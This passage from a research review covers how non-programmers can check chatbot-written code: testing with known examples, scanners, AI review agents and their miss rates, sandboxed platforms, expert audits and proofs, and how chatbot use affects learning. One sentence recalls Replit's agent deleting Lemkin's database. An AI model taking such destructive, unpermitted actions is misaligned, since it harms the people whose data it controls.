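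A user can test a website by entering a wrong password, or by logging in to one account and trying to open another account's pages. The wrong-password test would have revealed the flaw in the login that let everyone in. Neither test would have revealed that Moltbook's database was exposed, because strangers could reach it without going through the site's pages.

Sometimes a user doesn't know the right answer but does know how it should change when the input changes. Programmers call checking for that change metamorphic testing. Adding a failed payment shouldn't change the average order value, but in the first version of the shop's code it lowered the result from 50.00 to 33.33. Adding a free order should lower the average, but in the second version the result stayed at 50.00. The owner could notice both faults without calculating anything.

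A chatbot can suggest awkward inputs to test, but the user should decide the right answer for each. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which tests written by models reflected the models' patterns of error. A chatbot that has misread the rule about free orders may well repeat the mistake in its tests.

This method works best on missing cases and hidden errors. It is much less useful for faults that appear only when two people save something at the same time, or for security holes that can be exploited only by typing a particular piece of code. There don't seem to be good figures on how many faults non-programmers catch this way.

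### Automatic scanners

A scanner checks code against a list of rules without running it. One rule might flag any database command that includes text typed by a visitor, as in the user search that returned everyone's records. Many scanners are free, and a chatbot can help install one. Scanners are good at finding dangerous patterns, visible passwords and unused inputs. They can't detect that code leaves out free orders a shop wanted counted, because no general rule covers that.

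Language models now seem better than scanners at finding security problems. Yu and colleagues compared the two in 2024 on security defects from code reviews at two large software projects. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), all seven models consistently did better than the leading scanners. A scanner is still worth running because it is cheap and applies the same rules every time.

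The harder part for a non-programmer is deciding which warnings matter. The chatbot can explain them and propose repairs, but a repair may make a warning disappear without fixing the underlying problem, or break something that worked. The user should therefore run the known examples again after every repair.

### Review by another model

A second model can check code for almost any kind of fault, and the best models now find most of the bugs in published tests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source software and 800 from a large company's private code. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed, but the agents weren't told this. On the open-source changes, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, for about $3 a change.

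Human reviewers had originally caught half of the bugs. The agent found 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the ones reviewers had missed. Results were up to 25.5% lower on the company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project to find.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real security flaws from software such as Firefox. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. In about two thirds of the misses, the model reported a different problem in the right file. An expert might follow that lead to the actual flaw, but a non-programmer would probably ask for a fix to the wrong problem.

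False alarms are also a problem. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the study didn't measure how many were right. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models often reject correct code, particularly when told to reason at length. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. The AI suggestions they adopted added more length and complexity than the human ones, so someone who accepts every suggestion may end up with a needlessly complex program.

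Waiting until the reviewer reports no more problems doesn't work well either. After Yang and colleagues repaired each flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 still reported at least one problem in 85% of the changes. Some of those problems may have been real, but a non-programmer couldn't tell which.

A better approach is to ask the reviewer for an input that the code gets wrong, along with the result the code gives and the result it should give. The user can then run the code on that input and decide which result is right, without having to judge the code. This won't settle every complaint, especially about security or design. It does make up for a weakness of the review agents, which spent only about 8% of their steps running code.

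Reviewers do better with less code at a time. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a combined score for finding faults and avoiding false alarms was about 15 times higher on small changes than on large ones.

It may also help to start a new conversation for the review. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they would correct in somebody else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that models found more errors when they reviewed work in a new conversation. But when Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reanalysed that data without one doubtful set of records, the advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Starting a new conversation takes little effort, so it is still worth trying.

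Finding a fault doesn't guarantee better code. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one company's model wrote code, another company's model reviewed it, and the first model then decided which comments to act on. In 40 completed runs on 12 tasks, the review never changed whether the code passed a hidden set of tests. Twelve tasks are too few to show that AI review is useless, and the tests may not have covered what the reviewers found.

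### Faults that only the trade would notice

Models are worst at catching code that breaks a rule they have no information about. In March 2026, Zietsman reported three small experiments with faults planted in short Python functions. Claude first reviewed five functions with textbook errors, such as stopping a loop too early or getting the leap-year rule wrong. It found all five errors in each of five attempts.

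The next five functions broke conventions from particular trades. Claude found three of these faults every time and a fourth in four out of five attempts. It always missed the fifth, an unsuitable method of estimating interest rates, and raised a plausible concern about sorting instead.

In the third experiment, four AI tools reviewed five more functions of this kind. The table shows how many of five attempts found each fault:

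| What the code handled | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function worked roughly like this:

```python
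def reserve_minutes(engine):
    return 45 if engine == "jet" else 30
```

The rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston engines, so the code has the numbers reversed. Claude responded in all five attempts that the code followed the rule. A user who asked only for a second opinion would have become more confident in a dangerous mistake.

These experiments are very small. Running a model five times on one fault shows how consistent it is on that fault, but the sample is still one fault. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared two methods of AI review. One caught planted defects in 22 of 24 attempts and the other in 14 of 24. The difference looked significant until Kwon accounted for the attempts covering only eight cases. Zietsman's results show that detection can range from 0% to 100% depending on the rule and the model, but they don't show how often models miss such rules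 in practice.

Zietsman also wrote tests for each function, and these caught every fault, as expected, because they targeted the planted faults. At first, the code in the second experiment mistakenly included comments that stated the correct conventions. Claude could find the faults by comparing the code with these comments, so Zietsman had to remove the comments and start again. This is a good reason for non-programmers to state the rules of their trade in the request and give them to the reviewer too. For example, a loan officer could state that the bank's year has 360 days.

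### When two checks miss the same fault

A second check is most useful when it catches errors that the first one misses. The programmers who judged assertions missed 51% of the wrong ones. Two such reviewers would both miss about 26% of them (0.51 × 0.51) if they made their mistakes independently, but still 51% if they always missed the same ones.

Most pairs are somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

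*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *r* is 0 if the reviewers' mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. If *m* is 51% and *r* is 0.5, both reviewers miss about 38%.

AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. The eight models that Yang and colleagues tested all missed the same 23 of 265 flaws. If they had missed flaws independently, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 0.02%, so it would probably not have happened even once. Some flaws may be hard for everyone, or the models may have learned from similar material. The study can't separate these explanations. Three of the best models found 238 flaws between them, and the other five added only four.

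Having a model from another company review the code may help a little. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, a third of them code. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, combining reviews from three different models worked no better than combining three from the same model.

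After an AI review, a different kind of check is usually more useful than another AI review. If the chatbot and the AI reviewer both misunderstand what counts as a completed order, comparing the result with a known invoice total can still show that it is wrong.

Human reviewers caught half of the bugs in the open-source changes, and Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the rest. Together they would catch 82.1%, if people recognised every correct comment the model made. But the AI-written reviews in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) didn't help developers find more of the serious problems, though a much older model wrote them. It may also be better for people to form their own view before they read the AI's.

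### Platforms that limit what code can touch

Some platforms make certain mistakes impossible or limit the damage they can do. A spreadsheet tool might work only on a copy of the data, and a website builder might keep every customer's records private unless the owner shares them. The user gives up some freedom and perhaps pays a subscription, but doesn't have to notice every fault. If Replit's agent had had access only to a copy of Lemkin's database, deleting it would have left the original intact.

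*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes a test of cartokit, a map-making tool that prevents users from creating a program that fails to run. Participants using cartokit never got stuck on a broken program, while over half of those using GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant, at some point had code that produced no map.

But a map that appears on screen can still be wrong. People in the study mainly judged correctness by looking at the map, which wasn't always enough. Those using cartokit raised no concerns about the code's correctness. A platform that prevents crashes also removes one of the few warnings that non-programmers easily notice.

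The protection also has to be on, which it wasn't for Moltbook's database. Non-programmers are safer with a platform that blocks access by default.

### A targeted review by an expert

Expert review is the most expensive check, so it helps to ask a narrow question. "Can one customer see another customer's orders?" is better than "Is this code all right?" because the expert can go straight to the access rules and try to get past them. Payments, logins and anything that deletes data are other good subjects. The expert should also get the written purpose and examples, since they can't tell from the code what its owner wanted.

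In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, human reviewers were better than AI at catching maintainability problems, which make code hard to change later, but worse at catching severe bugs.

An expert and an AI model can find serious flaws together, as they did in PHP in 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let strangers run code on almost any server using it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, which belongs to Google, found the flaws independently some weeks later, also with AI models.

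Other teams had already used AI to examine PHP at length, so Calif didn't expect to find anything critical. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) credits the discovery to questions about a 2004 flaw in how PHP handled running out of memory. The company used only publicly available models and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Constantin reports that Calif also warned that today's models can't find every bug from a basic request.

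Paying for an expert review is no guarantee either. Professional auditors found the same memory problem in 2024, but they didn't prove that an attacker could use it, so it stayed unfixed for two more years.

### What a proof can settle

A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A person or a model writes the specification in formal logic, then writes an argument that the code always meets it. A program called a proof checker checks every step. If every step passes, no input can make the code violate that specification.

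The remaining danger is that the specification is wrong. Here are two attempts to say that a list contains a duplicate:

```text
A: for some i,          numbers[i] = numbers[i + 1]
B: for some i and j,    i < j  and  numbers[i] = numbers[j]
```

The faulty duplicate checker meets specification A because both compare only neighbouring numbers. A proof that the code meets A would therefore succeed, even though the function returns False for 3, 5, 3, which repeats 3. Specification B is correct, but a non-programmer may find the two specifications as hard to judge as the code.

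Zietsman makes the same point about tests written in advance. If they describe the wrong behaviour, passing them only confirms the mistake. A specification can also leave something out, so a proof that the shop's average is correct doesn't rule out strangers being able to read the shop's orders.

Examples with known answers are therefore still useful even when there is a proof. Someone who can't read specification A can still ask what it gives for 3, 5, 3 and see that the answer is wrong.

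### How much checking is enough

The right amount of checking depends on who suffers if the program is wrong. This table is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

| Stakes | Checks before use | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| A private script, such as a birthday quiz | Run it on a copy of any files, with two or three known examples | Not needed |
| A shared tool, such as a team's sales report | Also write down the rules, try awkward inputs, run a scanner, ask another model for counterexamples, and compare results with the old method for a while | Worth paying for if people will act on results they can't check another way |
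| Anything with other people's money, data or safety | All of the above, on a platform that blocks access by default and keeps backups | Before launch, and again after changes to logins, payments, stored data or safety rules |

A script can move down the table when someone puts it to a use that calls for more care, even if nobody changes its code. For example, the shop's average was a private calculation until the owner used it to set prices. A private script that can delete files or spend money also needs more care than a quiz.

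### Whether better models will make the human check unnecessary

The case that AI reviewers will replace human ones is stronger than it was a year ago. On the open-source changes, the best AI reviewer's score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found 58 security flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Human reviewers also miss many faults, and they cost far more than $3 a review. To replace a human reviewer, an AI only needs to be better than the person who would otherwise have checked the code.

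*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* concludes that AI should write and review code without people only for small changes with little at stake. The best agent missed more than a quarter of the known bugs, and did worse on private code. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because the comment and the description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much if they miss the same bugs.

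This argument isn't settled, but many developers already review code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line of code. Among people running fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell below 30%.

The two sides partly disagree because "the human check" covers two jobs. One is reading code to find mistakes, and models may well take over most of that. The other is deciding what the program should do. A better model might flag "completed orders" as unclear and prompt the shop owner to say whether free ones count, which would prevent the mistake at the start, but the owner would still have to answer.

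## How the skill is learned, and whether chatbots get in the way

Today's expert programmers mostly learned to judge code by writing, breaking and repairing it. A beginner who gets code from a chatbot can skip much of that practice but still needs the judgement it builds. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, describes this as a delicate problem for newcomers. A commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-written code, called it a "Catch-22" because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but engineers have so far become experienced by doing the work themselves.

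In most experiments so far, people learned less when a chatbot did the work for them. When they used it to explain things, they learned only slightly less, and sometimes more. Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, while expertise takes years to develop.

### Learning a new library with and without a chatbot

In the most direct test, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, but more than half had coded for at least seven years. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks.

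Half of the participants could use an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that saw their code and could write a full solution to either task. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's main ideas.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the company where the study took place. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of chatbot code needs most. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

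Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and many more of the errors involved Trio's central ideas. This function, based on one of the tasks, contains a mistake of that kind:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
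```

The function should wait 2.1 seconds before it prints, but it prints immediately because the second line is missing `await` at the start. Python warns that the program never "awaited" the sleep. Someone who gets this warning has to find out what `await` does, but someone who pastes in a correct version may never notice the word, and so may not see when a chatbot leaves it out.

This explanation fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that people need feedback to develop good intuition. But Shen and Tamkin didn't control how many errors people made, so they can't be sure that the errors caused the learning.

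The participants also had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, and nobody tested them again later. In a real job, they might have gone back to study the code. Still, the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced programmers may also learn less about a new tool when they use a chatbot.

### Using the same assistant in different ways

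Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted them by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
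| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code, much like the streamer who sent 31 error messages in a row, did worst and took longest.

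People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so what mattered was probably whether they tried to understand it.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A curious person might both ask more questions and remember more of the answers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes better evidence, from a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the drop in exam grades. The researchers decided which version students got, so the students' own habits are less likely to explain the results.

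*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, describes a set of trials with a total of 1,222 people. AI help improved their immediate performance but harmed their later performance without it. The harm occurred mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

### Replications and contrary findings

A more recent experiment with beginners gave similar results to the Trio study. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 computing students who wrote three short C programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for the web search group. But on ten questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% straight afterwards and 39% two days later, while the web search group scored 53% and 52%.

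Both groups forgot very little in those two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with. Some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which are harder to recall for someone who didn't write them. The lower scores therefore don't prove that these students would be worse at writing or reviewing their next program.

Not every study finds that AI impairs learning. Bergh and Vassar cite an early experiment in which AI helped novices write Python and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

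The clearest contrary result comes from outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

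The difference may be in how much people learn by writing. Students without AI spent about half their time producing text, which may not be the quickest way to learn facts about gene editing, while students with AI could spend more of their time reading. Programmers who don't write the code themselves miss the chance to make mistakes, and much of the learning may come from those mistakes. This is a possible explanation, but no experiment has compared the two subjects directly.

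Yao looked at a much longer period, following 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The site's records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for habits that AI would plausibly produce, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, users who showed these habits more strongly improved slightly less. A typical difference in the strength of these habits went with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain.

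Yao found no clear loss among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among the newest users who reached the main university contest, those who shifted more towards the pattern had somewhat better team scores, though that result was borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice. But the pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use, because careful programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt.

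### Practice on faults planted in a chatbot's code

Today's chatbots usually solve introductory exercises correctly, and students who never see a wrong answer have little reason to read the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried to give students a reason to check by adding faults to correct answers.

They did so in a first C course at the University of Auckland, where 917 students worked on up to five problems in 2,636 sessions. A student described the program they wanted, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. The system then ran the code against tests that the student couldn't see. If the code failed, the student got it unchanged. If it passed, the same model made several slightly broken versions, and the student got the first one that compiled but failed a test. For a problem about counting negative numbers, the result might look like this:

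```c
int count = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < size; i++) {
    if (array[i] < 0) {
        count += 2;
    }
}
```

The fourth line counts every negative number twice. This breaks the programming plan for a counter, so an expert might stop there.

The other faults arose naturally, typically because the student's prompt was unclear or the model made a mistake of its own. These are the students' responses when the first answer in a session was faulty:

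| | Natural fault | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Wrote another prompt first | 52% | 31% |
| Succeeded with that response | 51% | 90% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |

As the exercise was meant to encourage, students more often clarified the request when a prompt had gone wrong, and more often repaired the line when one line was wrong. But the success rates don't show that planted faults teach better, because a planted fault is a small change to a program that worked a moment earlier, which is naturally easier to repair than a program based on a misunderstanding of the task.

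The system also showed the students the failed tests, and the instructions had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, so they didn't have to notice errors unaided. The study is about how students repair code they know is wrong, whereas a reviewer first has to suspect that something is wrong.

One student compared the exercise to chess puzzles, which help players spot tactics in real games. Chess puzzles also share the exercise's main limitation, because the solver knows there is a good move to find, while nobody tells a player in a real game when to look for one.

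Many students described the exercise as useful practice in debugging and understanding code. About 52% agreed that the faults were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than a model's. Pădurean and colleagues didn't test whether the students improved at either skill, and they had no comparison group.

### Other ways to teach noticing

A teacher can also have students read a program and predict its output before they run it. The faulty rainfall code from earlier in this report would work well. Given readings of 10, 20 and 30, most students would probably predict an average of 20, but the program returns 1. They then have to find the faulty line to explain the difference. The teacher doesn't have to tell students that the code is faulty, and can mix in correct programs so that they don't expect a fault every time.

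Research on learning gives general support to exercises like this. Bergh and Vassar cite studies in which people remembered more in the long term when they had to produce or recall information themselves. Pădurean and colleagues cite evidence that learning to write code doesn't automatically make people good at debugging, which is a reason to teach debugging separately.

Tests of particular teaching methods have had mixed results. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-generated traces, which follow a program's execution step by step. The traces improved students' immediate results at Delft, mainly in a lesson on loops, but made no significant overall difference at Toronto.

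In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned to program algorithms with one of three AI systems. Those who had to build, run and debug code in a structured workbench improved more than those with an ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the workbench is the better kind of help, but because all three groups used AI, the study doesn't show whether people would have learned more without it.

Students can also learn to ask for explanations. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction in an introductory course improved how students prompted a chatbot when they wanted to learn. This is promising because people in the Trio study who asked for explanations did much better than those who asked only for code.

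None of these studies tested whether students later noticed a faulty line without a warning. Researchers could easily design a test in which students read a mixture of correct and faulty programs, with no failed tests to help them, and decide which to accept. The researchers would count both the faults students missed and the correct programs they rejected, because a course that only made students more suspicious would lead them to miss fewer faults but reject more correct programs.

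### Whether experts lose the skill they have

Experts who now write little code might lose skill they already have. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had an AI system that flags suspicious growths, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after they got it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

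*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. The study compared the periods without assigning anyone to use AI, so something else may have changed between them.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Scientific American also describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant went offline, still worked faster than they had before they had it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average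 gain, but more of them did either well or badly.

The senior lawyers presumably knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts by judging them, and expert programmers may be able to do the same with a chatbot's code. The accountants' system did the work without requiring much judgement from them. If that difference matters, experts who read and correct a chatbot's code should keep more of their skill than experts who only approve it.

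There don't seem to be any good measurements of how well experienced programmers find faults before and after they start using chatbots. Some developers in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* describe a collective loss of skill, but people may be poor judges of this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a warning that AI assistants may weaken skills in ways their users can't detect.

### The supply of junior programmers

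People also need jobs to become experts, and beginners are finding those jobs harder to get. The unemployment rate among recent US graduates in computer science and computer engineering is around 7.1%, according to the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). This is partly because so many students chose the subject during the boom. Enrolment in four-year US computer science programmes has since fallen, by 8.1% in 2025–26, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research.

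Economists disagree about how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records up to June 2026 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and they caution that it doesn't prove AI was the cause.

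In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame rising interest rates instead. They found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Advertisements for junior and senior positions then fell at about the same pace.

The best evidence that AI has played some part comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which studied 5,414 companies that already used GitHub to manage their code. Companies were more likely to buy GitHub Copilot when their existing contract came up for review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed. The researchers could therefore compare companies with earlier reviews to companies with later ones, all of which faced the same interest rates.

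Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at companies that adopted Copilot because of an earlier review. These companies didn't hire fewer experienced engineers or lay off more people. But other economic forces explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022, by their estimate, so both sides of the dispute are partly right. Their data end in mid-2025, before the current generation of agents, and some of the beginners these companies didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

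### The case for a different kind of expert

Perhaps the next experts won't need to learn the same way. Most programmers never read the machine code their compilers produce, and few people consider this a dangerous loss of skill. If chatbots become similarly reliable, expertise may shift from reading code to writing specifications and designing tests.

Some of that shift has already happened. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites research at one software organisation in which creative problem-solving, skill with AI and knowledge of the field had replaced coding as the abilities employers wanted most.

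Evidence from chess is also somewhat encouraging. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But the computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to choose every move themselves. Someone who has a chatbot write the whole program gets much less practice making decisions.

The comparison with compilers is also imperfect, because a compiler translates a precise language by fixed rules, while a request to a chatbot can be as ambiguous as the shop owner's. Somebody has to notice the ambiguity and choose an input that exposes it. Programmers learn to think of the empty list or the missing payment largely because such cases have broken their own programs.

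They might be able to learn this from a chatbot's programs instead. A student who spent a year looking for counterexamples in generated code would see many failures, possibly more than a student who spent the year writing programs by hand. Nobody seems to have compared students who learned in these two ways.
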